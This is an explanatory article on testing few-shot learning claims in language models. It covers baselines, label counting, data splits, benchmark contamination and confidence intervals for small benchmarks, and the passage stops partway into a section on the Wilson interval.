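# Testing few-shot and one-shot learning claims in language models: benchmark size, held-out data and random baselines

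## What a few-shot claim says and what a test of it must measure

Few-shot learning, for a language model, means getting better at a task, such as sorting film reviews or solving arithmetic problems, after being shown a few solved examples. The examples can accompany a description of the task or replace it. A few-shot claim is that the examples raised the model's accuracy, or that a new way of choosing or using them raised it further. Nearly all such claims rest on a difference between two benchmark scores. How strong this evidence is depends on what the researchers compared and how much the scores would change if they repeated the whole experiment.

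Every such test uses two kinds of labelled question. An *example* is a labelled case given to the model to learn from. An *item* is a question used to score the model, so researchers withhold its answer. A benchmark is a collection of items with an answer key, and the score is usually the share of items the model gets right. For instance, in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) took their examples from the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, and scored models on its 1,300 test problems. A "k-shot" score is one the model reached with k examples, and a zero-shot score is one it reached with none.

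A model can use examples in three ways. In-context learning, which takes the least compute, puts them into the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, don't change, and nothing carries over to the next prompt. Fine-tuning changes the weights to make the labelled answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers during training, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training changes the weights to make the right answers more likely. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, did this with a single maths problem. They copied it until it filled a training batch of 128, had the model write eight answers to each copy, and gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The accuracy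 of a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on the MATH500 benchmark rose from 36.0% to 73.6%.

"Learning from a single example" can also mean memorising a training example after seeing it once. Howard and Whitaker (2023), in *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, fine-tuned a model on science exam questions and saw its error on those questions fall abruptly at the start of each new pass through the data. They attributed these drops to the model memorising questions after one viewing. This finding concerns the training questions, whereas a few-shot claim concerns items the model has not seen, and memorising an example need not help with those.

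### How GPT-3 set the reporting convention

The habit of printing zero-, one- and few-shot scores side by side goes back to 2020 and GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, which was very large for its time. Until then, researchers usually adapted a language model by fine-tuning it on thousands of labelled cases or more. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, left the weights alone and ran the model with no examples, with one, and with as many as the prompt could hold, typically 10 to 100. They kept one-shot apart from few-shot because it comes closest to the way people explain some tasks to each other. Some of their results, in percent of items right:

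| Benchmark | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| WebQuestions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
| LAMBADA | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| StoryCloze | 83.2 | 84.7 | 87.7 |
| HellaSwag | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 |

The terms became widely used, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) presents them as the standard division of in-context learning. According to Pushkin and colleagues, few-shot prompting is still the standard protocol in many official model releases.

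Scores that rise from zero-shot to one-shot to few-shot can reflect more than learning from the examples. On LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, the few-shot prompt presented the task as filling in a blank and the zero-shot prompt used another format, so the ten-point gain combines the effect of the examples with that of the format. Brown and colleagues also left open whether the model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one from its training. Where a benchmark had a separate development set, they tried several values of k on it and used the best one for the test. The few-shot score then depends on more labelled cases than the prompt contains, which is why Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, reserve the term "true few-shot learning" for work in which researchers make every choice using only the few examples.

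### Three claims that need three comparisons

Papers often conflate three claims, any of which can be true while the other two are false: that examples help at all, that the chosen examples help more than others, and that the proposed method learns more than other methods from the same examples.

A test of whether examples help at all must compare a prompt with examples to one without them, on the same model and the same items. The hard part is choosing a fair zero-shot prompt. When Pushkin and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only the GSM8K problem, it got 67.3% right. With examples from the training set it reached 80.3% at best, an apparent gain of 13 points. But adding "Let's think step by step" to the zero-shot prompt raised the score to 81.4%. Sixteen examples written by the model itself did better still, at 84.4%. Mathstral-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, scored 83.8% with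 the problem alone and 74.2% with the best prompt that used human-written examples.

Some of the apparent benefit of examples comes from how answers are scored. In the same experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, given one training-set example, scored 3.0% when the script looked for the answer in the dataset's own notation and 86.9% when a follow-up prompt had the model state its final number. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found a similar fault in common evaluation software, which took the last number in the output as the answer although zero-shot answers were often inside a box command. Examples taught the model the expected format, which made them appear to improve its reasoning. After the scoring was corrected, eight examples did no better than none in most of the configurations tested on recent strong models, though older models such as LLaMA2-7B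 still gained a good deal.

Even a real gain over zero-shot may not be the improvement one has in mind. *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification* (Karakaş and Şimşek, 2026) tested whether models could tell if each of 147 Turkish sentences contained a certain kind of idiomatic phrase. Its "one-shot" prompt, which held one positive and one negative example per verb, raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B from 66.7% to 82.3% but lowered that of Llama 3.1 8B from 64.6% to 54.4%. Llama identified none of the 49 idiomatic sentences without examples and 87.8% with them, but its accuracy on literal sentences with the same verbs fell from 95.9% to 28.6%. The examples seem to have mostly changed which label Llama gave more often.

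The claim that *these* examples help more than others must be tested against a different baseline of equally many other examples in the same format, usually chosen at random. In *Large Language Models are Demonstration Pre-Selectors for Themselves* (2025), Gemma-2 (2B) scored 68.0% on the sentence-classification benchmark SUBJ with five random examples and 91.5% with five chosen for their similarity to the test item. On GSM8K, however, *Don't Take Things Out of Context* (2025) found that choosing examples by similarity had no dependable advantage over random selection and did markedly worse in some settings. Neither comparison shows whether examples help at all, since the better of two sets may still be worse than no examples. Cheng and colleagues found roughly this when they compared several published selection methods with a zero-shot prompt.

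Testing the claim that a method learns more from the same examples requires keeping the examples fixed and changing only how they are used. Earlier work had argued that in-context learning generalises to unfamiliar kinds of data better than fine-tuning does. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (2023) matched the model, its size and the number of examples, and got a different result: with 16 examples, fine-tuning a model of 6.7 billion weights did about as well as in-context learning with one of 30 billion. A later study that also matched the data, *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), found that in-context learning can generalise more flexibly. Its datasets were built to keep their content separate from what the models already knew. Learning such content is different from learning a text-classification task, so I would hesitate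 to call the two results a contradiction, but they do not establish a general ranking of the two methods either.

### The quantity that a general claim is about

Each of these comparisons yields a difference between two percentages on a particular list of items. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, people report that a model answered 430 of 500 questions because they expect the number to generalise beyond those questions. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two quantities in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a publication of the US standards institute NIST. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the fixed set of items, and *generalized accuracy* is performance across the wider population of similar items. According to NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of that publication, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark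 accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

A few-shot method has to work with new sets of examples as well as new test items. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, illustrates the difference with two products. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells needs one accurate classifier, which it can build once and install in every machine. A company that sells an e-mail program with a junk filter that learns from each user needs a good learning *algorithm*, because every user will supply different examples. A team that wants one prompt for one product is like the blood-cell company. A paper that recommends a way of choosing examples is making a claim about a learning algorithm, since its readers will apply the method to their own examples.

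So the quantity behind a general claim is the expected accuracy of a method over new items, new example draws and new seeds. An example draw is one random choice of which examples the model receives, and a seed is the number that fixes the random part of a training or generation run. In symbols, for a method *M*:

*a*(*M*) = E[ *s*(*M*, *D*, *r*, *x*) ]

Here *x* is an item, *D* is a draw of examples, *r* is a seed, and *s* is 1 if the model answers the item correctly and 0 otherwise. E is the average over infinitely many fresh choices of *x*, *D* and *r*. Perez and colleagues define nearly the same quantity, using loss instead of accuracy. The gain from a new method is *a*(new) − *a*(old), and Dietterich's null hypothesis, which a test tries to reject, is that this gain is zero. If the method selects its own examples, *D* is the pool it selects from, because even a deterministic selection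 rule gives different results on different pools.

Under this definition, anyone making the claim must say which populations they mean. Karakaş and Şimşek do so by presenting their score on 147 sentences as evidence about behaviour under controlled contrasts, not as an estimate of accuracy on Turkish text in general.

An ordinary run uses one draw of examples, one seed and one set of test items, so it gives a single sample of what the method can do. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) treats a benchmark result as one realisation of a random variable. If all items share one prompt, a lucky draw raises the whole score. Brown and colleagues drew fresh examples for every item, so lucky and unlucky draws partly cancelled out within one run.

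Several things could have come out differently:

- Another set of items of the same kind would contain more, or fewer, that the model can answer.
- Other examples, or the same ones in another order, would change some of the answers.
- A small change in the wording or layout of the prompt can move the score.
- A model that samples its text can answer the same item correctly once and wrongly the next time.
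- Where training is involved, the random starting values and the order of the data affect the final weights.
- A second search over settings, such as the learning rate or the number of examples, might have ended on other values.
- Errors in the answer key, or in the script that reads the answers, turn right answers into wrong ones and the reverse.

The relative size of these sources of variation depends on the setting. Bouthillier and colleagues varied them one at a time on five tasks with conventional neural networks. Resampling the data mattered most, and the starting values generally contributed less than half as much variance. The total variation was about as large as the typical published improvement. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared large numbers of language models in pairs, question by question, and found that generating the answers again typically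 caused more variation than the choice of questions.

### A gain of five items

In a hypothetical experiment, a research group tests a new method for choosing the examples in a prompt, using a benchmark of 40 items with two possible answers each. With a baseline prompt of randomly drawn examples, the model gets 22 items right, or 55%. With the same number of examples chosen by the new method, the same model gets 27 right, or 67.5%, a gain of five items or 12.5 percentage points. Benchmarks of this size are fairly common. AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, three competition sets on which Wang and colleagues report results, have only 30 or 40 questions each.

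The result appears to be evidence about whether these examples help more than others. It can't show whether examples help at all, because nobody ran the model without any, and guessing alone would get 20 items right on average.

Before believing that the method works, a reader would want to know whether the lead would hold on another 40 items. The totals also don't show how many items the two prompts disagree on. The new prompt may have gained five items and lost none, or gained fifteen and lost ten. The baseline is a single random draw, so it would help to know how often other random draws reach 27. It would also help to know how many labelled cases the method used, whether any of the 40 items were among them, and how many versions of the prompt the group tried before this one. Other things to check are whether the two prompts differ in anything besides the choice of examples, such as length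 or the balance of the two labels, and whether the model had seen some of the items in training.

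## Counting every labelled example and keeping test data separate

The number in "5-shot" does not include labelled cases used to choose the five examples, the wording of the prompt or the settings of a training run. Suppose each prompt in the hypothetical experiment holds five examples, but the new method chose its five by assembling candidate sets from a pool of 100 labelled cases and scoring each set on 100 more. Both methods would use 5-shot prompts, but the new method used 200 labels to get 27 of the 40 items right, while the baseline used five to get 22 right.

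The imbalance can be much larger in published work. *LAMP* (2026) presents a way of adapting models that match images to text. On the satellite image collection EuroSAT, it beat its baseline by 5.3 points with one model and 6.7 with another, after learning from four labelled images per class. But the search for its settings used 540 labelled validation images per class. With only one validation image per class, the search chose the version without the method's main corrections in 19 of 20 runs. Even a "zero-shot" score can depend on labelled examples. Perez and colleagues noticed in the public code of CLIP, an OpenAI image model, that its developers had tuned prompts and label names on the 1.28 million labelled training images of the ImageNet benchmark.

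The remedy is to count every label that influenced the choice of prompt, settings, training objective or model design, and to compare the method with others that used the same number of labels. The new method in the hypothetical experiment used 200. It could be compared with a model fine-tuned on all 200 cases, a prompt containing as many of them as fit, or the best of several random sets of five, chosen using the same 100 validation labels. If one of these also gets 27 items right, the labels probably explain the gain better than the method does. The answers to the 40 test items are not counted, provided nobody used them to choose anything.

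### Three settings that share the name "few-shot"

Perez and colleagues sort few-shot work by the labelled data that researchers have available.

- In *multi-distribution* few-shot learning, they have many other tasks, each with its own small training and validation sets. They can use these to train the model to learn quickly, or to find settings that they then carry over to the new task.
- In *tuned* few-shot learning, they have one task and give the model a few examples of it, but choose the prompt or settings on a large validation set.
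- In *true* few-shot learning, they have only the few examples.

Comparing scores across these settings is misleading, although Perez and colleagues cite papers that do it. A method tuned on validation labels should be compared with ordinary supervised learning on the training and validation labels combined. Someone with five labelled cases and no related datasets can estimate how well a method will work only from results in the true few-shot setting.

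### Choosing a prompt with five labelled examples

Someone in that position can still compare prompts by making the examples take turns as questions. Perez and colleagues tested two standard ways of doing so, cross-validation and minimum description length (MDL). With five examples the schedules look like this:

| Example the model must label | In the prompt, cross-validation | In the prompt, MDL |
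| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | none |
| 2 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 1, 2 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

At each step the researcher notes the probability *p* that the model gives to the correct label and converts it to a loss, −ln *p*, which is zero for complete certainty and grows as *p* falls. The candidate prompt with the lowest average loss wins. For example *k*, with text *xₖ* and label *yₖ*, the two averages are:

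CV = −(1/5) Σ ln *p*( *yₖ* | *xₖ*, the other four examples )

MDL = −(1/5) Σ ln *p*( *yₖ* | *xₖ*, examples 1 to *k* − 1 )

The name MDL (minimum description length) comes from data compression, where labels take less space to store the better a model predicts them. MDL also takes less computation than cross-validation, because a language model can score all five labels in one pass through the text instead of five. Perez and colleagues compared prompts by loss instead of accuracy because, with only five examples, many prompts would get the same number right.

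The choice of wording can depend on a single example, as an invented case shows. In cross-validation, wording A gives the correct labels probabilities of 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.55, while wording B gives them 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.20. The average losses are 0.36 for A and 0.41 for B, so A is selected, although B did better on four of the five examples. With a different fifth example, whose correct label had a probability of 0.90 under B, B's average loss would have been 0.11.

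Perez and colleagues tested this kind of selection on nine models, from a small version of GPT-2 to the largest GPT-3. Their main benchmark was LAMA, in which the model completes factual statements such as "The birthplace of Dante was". It covered 41 relations, such as a person's birthplace, with about 12 candidate wordings for each. The model received five examples, and the researchers averaged results over all 120 possible orders. Prompts chosen by either criterion closed only 20–40% of the gap between the average wording and the best one, and scored 5 to 7 points below the best. For most model sizes, a prompt chosen by cross-validation beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time. In roughly 27% of cases, selection lowered accuracy by about 13%.

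Neither more computation nor more labels solved the problem. Increasing the number of examples from five to as many as 40 brought no consistent improvement in the models tested, which had up to 6.7 billion weights. However, the best wording's score is an inflated standard for comparison, because the researchers identified that wording by its held-out score, which was partly luck.

The same weakness affected the ranking of two methods. ADAPET, a fine-tuning method that learns from 32 examples, had a published average of 77.3 on the SuperGLUE language benchmark, against 74.1 for an earlier method, PET. ADAPET's developers had used validation labels to pick its settings. When Perez and colleagues picked two of those settings by cross-validation on the 32 examples, ADAPET's average fell to 73.0, below PET's score and slightly below the 73.9 that choosing the two settings at random would give.

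All nine language models predate the instruction-tuned models now in use, so the percentages are best treated as historical results. But ranking a dozen prompts with only five labelled examples is still difficult.

### How strict the standard should be

Choosing settings is more workable with slightly more labelled examples. In *FewNLU*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues compared ways of dividing 64 labelled cases to choose settings for PET. Their own method, Multi-Splits, repeatedly divides the cases at random into training and development parts and averages the development scores. With four rounds, cross-validation trains on 48 cases and checks on 16, while an even Multi-Splits division uses 32 for each. Settings chosen by either method averaged 78.4 on the test set, against 76.0 for MDL. But the rank correlation between development and test scores was about 0.2 higher with Multi-Splits. Training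 on fewer cases did little harm, which suggests that picking the right settings was a bigger obstacle than having too little training data.

Zheng and colleagues also questioned the common workaround of taking "fixed" settings from earlier papers and doing no tuning. Those settings often look good because someone has already seen how they performed on the test set. They also transfer poorly. On one task, settings that suited an older model gave a newer one an average score of 67.4% across five prompt wordings, and retuning raised the average to 70.4%. Prompt wording had a larger effect, with scores ranging from 61.1% to 80.3% under the same fixed settings.

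Schick and Schütze (2021), who developed PET, wrote the main reply to Perez and colleagues. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, they argued that a method can do well without a validation set if it doesn't have to choose a prompt. PET fine-tunes a separate model for each of several wordings, uses these models to label unlabelled text, and trains a final classifier on the result. With 10 or 100 examples and 23 wordings per task, it beat even the best single wording on all three datasets tested. Four wordings worked nearly as well as 23.

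RAFT is a benchmark of 11 practical classification tasks with 50 labelled examples each. It has no validation set, and its test labels are hidden. PET averaged 69.6 on RAFT, compared with 62.7 for GPT-3 and 73.5 for non-expert humans. A later fine-tuning method, described in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022), reached 75.8 with the benchmark's standard prompts.

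These results are good evidence that few-shot learning works without a large validation set from the same task. They don't refute the finding about prompt selection, since PET succeeds by avoiding such selection. Schick and Schütze also used what they had learned on their three datasets to phrase the RAFT prompts, so the RAFT result is multi-distribution learning by the definitions of Perez and colleagues.

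Few practitioners need to limit themselves to five labels, and Perez and colleagues accept that collecting more is simplest where labels are cheap. Some researchers still use the strict setting. *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (2025), which studies image models, makes the absence of a validation set part of the task. Requiring the strict setting seems right when a paper claims that a method suits people who have almost no labels. For other claims, it is enough to count all the labels used and compare methods at the same total.

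However, using a small validation set can be worse than using none. In an image experiment in *The Sample Complexity of Parameter-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025), ordinary selection with 32 or fewer validation shots produced a worse model than the zero-shot one it started from. A more cautious selection rule avoided the loss, and the two rules did about equally well from 64 shots upwards. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development cases right but differed by 8.3 points on 120 held-out cases. *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows* (2026) reports that when an automatic prompt optimiser was given more rounds on 59 validation cases, its average performance fell below that of the starting prompt.

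### Dividing the labelled data

Researchers usually divide the labelled cases into examples for the model to learn from, a validation set for making choices, and a test set for the final score.

1. Remove duplicates, then group the cases that resemble each other because they share a source article, a topic, an author or a template.
2. Assign whole groups to the test set first, then to the validation set, and leave the rest as examples. If the cases are unrelated, each one is its own group and a plain random split will do.
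3. Make every choice with the examples and the validation set. If there are too few labels for a separate validation set, use cross-validation or Multi-Splits on the examples.
4. Fix the method and the baseline, including prompts and scoring script, and run both on the test set once.
5. Report the size of each part, all the prompts and settings considered, the rule for choosing among them, and the number of test runs.

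Grouping matters because a random split can put one question about an article among the examples and another in the test set. The example may then reveal a fact that helps with the test item, and the score will overstate how well the method does on unfamiliar articles. If the 40 items of the hypothetical benchmark and the pool of 100 cases were drawn from the same eight articles, this overlap might explain part of the five-item lead.

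### A validation gain of 0.202 and a test gain of 0.079

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, made such a split and reported what they would have concluded without it. Their system searches a fixed collection of documents and writes reports with citations. A reward between 0 and 1 measures whether the answer is correct and whether the sources support it, and language models do most of the judging. GEPA, an automatic optimiser, rewrote the system's two prompts using records of the system's attempts. A small set of labelled tasks determines which prompt is chosen, so the study raises the same issue as a few-shot claim, though it doesn't make one in the narrow sense.

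The researchers grouped questions by source article and put each group entirely in the training, validation or test set. The training and validation sets each had 24 tasks on 12 topics, and the test set had 500 tasks on 254 other topics. GEPA produced six new versions of the starting prompts. The best of them raised the reward on the validation tasks from 0.672 to 0.874, a gain of 0.202. The same prompts raised it on the test tasks from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 with a 95% interval of 0.051 to 0.107. The improvement is real, but the validation score overstated it by a factor of about 2.6.

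The starting prompts account for 0.030 of the 0.123 discrepancy, because they happened to score that much lower on the validation tasks than on the test tasks, which left more room to improve on validation. The other 0.093 is the amount by which the winner scored higher on validation than on test.

Memorisation looked like the obvious cause, since nearly half of the winning text was a list of training questions with their answers. Lumer and colleagues checked by scoring the prompts on those 24 training questions. The gain there was only 0.090, close to the test gain, so the list seems to have earned almost nothing. With 24 questions run once each, this is a rough estimate. Repeating the whole optimisation with different seeds gave further evidence:

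| Run | Validation gain (24 tasks) | Test gain (500 tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.202 | 0.079 |
| Second | 0.290 | 0.130 |
| Third | 0.147 | 0.112 |

The difference between the two gains varies from about 0.03 to 0.16, more than one would expect if a stable amount of memorised material caused it. The paper attributes it mainly to selecting candidates on a few noisily judged tasks, where the winner tends to be lucky as well as good. Other optimisers show the same pattern. *Simplicity Goes Far* (2026) reports gaps between validation and test accuracy of at least 44 points where the validation set was small and scores on it were near the maximum, and 11.4 points on a task with a larger validation set.

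### Reusing the test set

A test set stops being a test set once its scores influence the method. If the group in the hypothetical experiment checked its score on the 40 items after each revision and kept the revisions that raised it, those items were a validation set and the experiment had no test set. The same thing happens more slowly across a field when researchers adopt settings because earlier papers reported good test scores with them.

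Perez and colleagues recommend running the final method directly on the test set, ideally once, and doing any further analysis on validation data. Settings that others tuned on the same benchmark need to be retuned using only the few labelled examples. Readers can check whether a paper reports the number of test runs, and whether the method keeps its lead on new items that were unavailable while it was being developed. Hiding the test labels, as RAFT does, makes accidental cheating harder, but a team that submits many times can still learn from its scores.

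### Training on test text without the labels

Some benchmarks release the text of their test items and withhold only the answers. RAFT's organisers encouraged participants to train on this text, and Schick and Schütze trained their final classifier on it. Training on test text without the answers less obviously inflates scores than training on labelled test items does.

Dubey (2024), in *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data*, measured the effect of this pretraining on 25 text-classification tasks. For each task, Dubey drew separate sets of labelled training cases, labelled test cases and extra unlabelled texts. Dubey trained one copy of the model to predict words in the extra texts and another to predict words in the test texts, then trained both on the same 50 or 100 labelled cases. A third copy was trained only on the labelled cases. Dubey repeated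 this 20 to 100 times per task with BERT and GPT-2.

Training on the extra texts raised average accuracy by 2.2 to 6.3 points, depending on the model and the amount of data. Using the test texts instead of the extra texts changed average accuracy by −0.39 to +0.48 points, with no consistent direction. A zero-shot version with a larger model, Mistral 7B, also showed no inflation. The repetitions were essential because when Dubey reanalysed his data with a single draw per task, as most benchmarks would provide, there was a 47% chance of finding an apparently significant bias in one direction or the other.

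So using unlabelled test text in place of other text from the same source looks fairly harmless. Dubey didn't test methods like PET, which also assign predicted labels to the text, or the case where researchers read the test items and adjust their method by hand. A comparison can also be unfair simply because one method had several hundred relevant texts and the other had none. To check for this, researchers can find out what unlabelled text each method used and give the baseline the same amount.

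### Contamination

A careful split can't remove contamination, which is the presence of benchmark items, or close copies of them, in the data a model was trained on before the researchers obtained it. Contamination is common because public benchmarks end up in text collected from the web. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), an audit of Meta's Llama 2 found significant contamination in over 16% of MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions.

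When two prompts are tested on the same model, memorised test items can inflate both scores, so subtracting one score from the other cancels some of the inflation. The rest can make the gain look smaller or larger than it is. Examples cannot improve the answer to an item the model has already memorised, which reduces the measured gain, but a prompt that resembles the benchmark's published format may trigger recall and increase it. If the method involves training, contamination also means that it may be bringing out memorised answers instead of teaching the model anything, as critics suspect with MATH500.

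Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, use the term more broadly, for any route by which information about the answers bypasses the ability under test. They distinguish five kinds by the remedy each requires:

| Kind | What reached the model | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | The item itself, perhaps reworded | Keep items private, or remove copies from the training data |
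| Derivative | The document behind the item | Trace sources, or write items that combine several |
| Temporal | The outcome that the item asks the model to predict | Ask about matters still open when training ended |
| Distributional | Many items built on the same pattern | Change names and numbers, or generate new items |
| Acquired | The answer, found during the test | Block access to it and read the records of the run |

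A private test set deals only with the first of these. The distributional kind is a particular problem for small benchmarks built from templates, because training on some of the items can help with the others. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched part of the Olmo 3 model's public training data for differently worded equivalents of benchmark problems. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a programming benchmark. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. They then trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half the model had not seen. When duplicates were as rare as they estimate them to be in real training data, accuracy on the unseen items still rose by 10 to 11 points.

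Where the training data is public, the most direct check is to search it for the test items, including reworded versions. For other models, auditors have to infer exposure from behaviour, for instance by testing whether the model predicts the benchmark's text unusually well. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three such detectors on 25 models and got the correct result in only 201 of 335 cases. The most successful detector needs a comparison set of similar text that was certainly not in the model's training data. Detectors can also flag harmless exposure. In Dubey's experiment, one flagged a model that had been trained on unlabelled test text, although its accuracy was not measurably inflated.

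A negative result may only mean that the benchmark was too small. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give an approximate formula for the smallest share of exposed items that a detector has an 80% chance of noticing, at a 5% rate of false alarms:

*α* ≈ 2.486 / ( *e* √*m* )

Here *m* is the number of items, and *e* is the difference between the detector's average scores on seen and unseen items, in standard deviations. If *e* is 0.5, contamination of a 500-item benchmark becomes detectable once about 22% of the items have leaked. With 40 items, the figure is about 79%. Shihab and colleagues found the formula unreliable for small samples, so the second figure is only a rough guide, but "no evidence of contamination" clearly means little for a benchmark of that size. Detectors with stronger signals need fewer items. In *The Illusion of Reasoning*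 (2026), auditors who could read a deliberately contaminated model's internal probabilities needed only 50 to 100 items to expose it, while a check based on accuracy alone needed 200 to 500.

Another common check compares scores on items from before and after the model's training cutoff. A drop on the newer items may mean that the model trained on the older ones, or that the newer ones are harder or cover different subjects. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) shows how misleading such differences can be. One detector seemed to recognise training data when the seen and unseen texts came from different periods, but its performance fell to chance when the researchers randomly chose which texts a model would train on.

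In the hypothetical experiment, the group would learn more from writing new items than from running a detector on the old ones. It could rewrite its 40 questions with different names and numbers but the same difficulty, then run both prompts on the new versions. Angulo and colleagues advise choosing the kinds of change before any scoring and reporting the results on the original and altered items together. If the new prompt does better only on the original items, familiarity with the benchmark is a plausible explanation, though with 40 items chance could produce the same pattern.

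## Putting an interval on a score from a few dozen items

The new prompt in the hypothetical experiment got 27 of 40 items right, or 67.5%. That score is an estimate of the share it would get right on an unlimited supply of similar items. Even with clean test data, chance alone can easily move a score on 40 items by eight points in either direction.

### The standard error of an accuracy

Call the share for unlimited items *p*, and score each item 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if it doesn't. The average item score is then *p*. An item's squared distance from that average is (1 − *p*)² with probability *p*, and *p*² with probability 1 − *p*, which averages out at *p*(1 − *p*). This is the variance of one item. The variances of independent items add up, so the number right among *n* items, which follows a binomial distribution, has a variance of *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing the number right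 by *n* to get a score divides the variance by *n*². The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and *p*:

SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

In percentage points, this comes to:

| Items | True accuracy 50% | True accuracy 80% | True accuracy 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.1 | 7.3 | 4.0 |
| 40 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
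| 500 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

The standard error of a score is largest at 50% accuracy. It falls with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items.

*p* is unknown, so researchers usually substitute the observed score. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent item scores roughly follows a bell curve, with 95% of values within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. The usual 95% interval is therefore the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If the method works, such intervals contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the experiment.

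Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) computed such intervals for models with 7 billion weights in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. The intervals extended 8.3 points either side of the score on COPA, which has 100 items, and 0.7 points on MMLU, which has 14,042. Most papers give no interval. Arawjo (2026) reports in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers include any statistics.

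### Does a fixed list of items need an error bar?

One objection to putting an interval on a benchmark score is that a complete count has no sampling error. The AIME 2025 II competition, for example, is a fixed list of 15 problems, and researchers run a model on every one of them.

This is correct if the question is how a prompt does on those particular items. If the model also gives the same answers every time, its score on the list is exact. If its answers vary between runs, the score is uncertain, but by less than the binomial formula implies. Let *pᵢ* be the probability that the model gets item *i* right, and let *p* be the average of these probabilities. Then

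*p*(1 − *p*) = average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) + variance of the *pᵢ* between items

Only the first term on the right matters for a fixed list, because the items and their difficulties stay the same when the test is repeated. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, gives the extreme case of a model that always solves half the items and never solves the others. It scores 50% on every run. For 40 such items, the binomial formula still gives a standard error of eight points. Those eight points measure how much the score would change if someone wrote 40 different items, since the new list might contain 16 or 24 that the model can solve.

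A general few-shot claim extends to items outside the benchmark, so it concerns generalized accuracy. The usual approach treats the benchmark as a random sample from a large, unseen population of similar questions. Keller and colleagues conclude that, under that assumption, the simple interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for accuracy on the fixed benchmark. Ye sees a use for both targets. An audit of a fixed item bank calls for the narrower interval, while whether reinforcement learning reduces the range of problems a model can solve is usually a question about the wider population.

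The mistake can go in the other direction when researchers run each item several times and pool the answers as if each came from a separate item. Ye cites Zhou and colleagues, who found that in tests of code-writing models, the pooled interval was about twice as wide as it should be for performance on the fixed problems and about half as wide as it should be for performance on new ones.

The population is hypothetical, because competition organisers don't draw problems at random, and no interval can correct for a benchmark that is easier or narrower than the task people care about. The binomial interval also leaves out the variation that comes from which examples are drawn for the prompt, so it is best read as a minimum for the uncertainty in a general claim.

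### Where the usual formula breaks down

For 27 of 40, the usual formula gives a reasonable interval of 53–82%, but it fails for scores near 100%. If a model gets 20 of 20 items right, the standard error is √(1 × 0 / 20) = 0 and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though twenty right answers can't establish that a model never makes mistakes. With 19 of 20 right, the interval runs from 85% to 105%.

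Both failures come from using the observed score in the formula where the true accuracy belongs. For example, a model whose true accuracy is 95% gets all 20 items right in 36% of repetitions, and the interval then shrinks to the single point 100%, which excludes the true value. The intervals from rare low scores also exclude it, so overall the nominal 95% interval contains the true accuracy in only 64% of repetitions.

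### The Wilson interval and the Beta posterior

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids the substitution. It consists of every true accuracy *p* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, where the standard error is the one that *p* itself implies:

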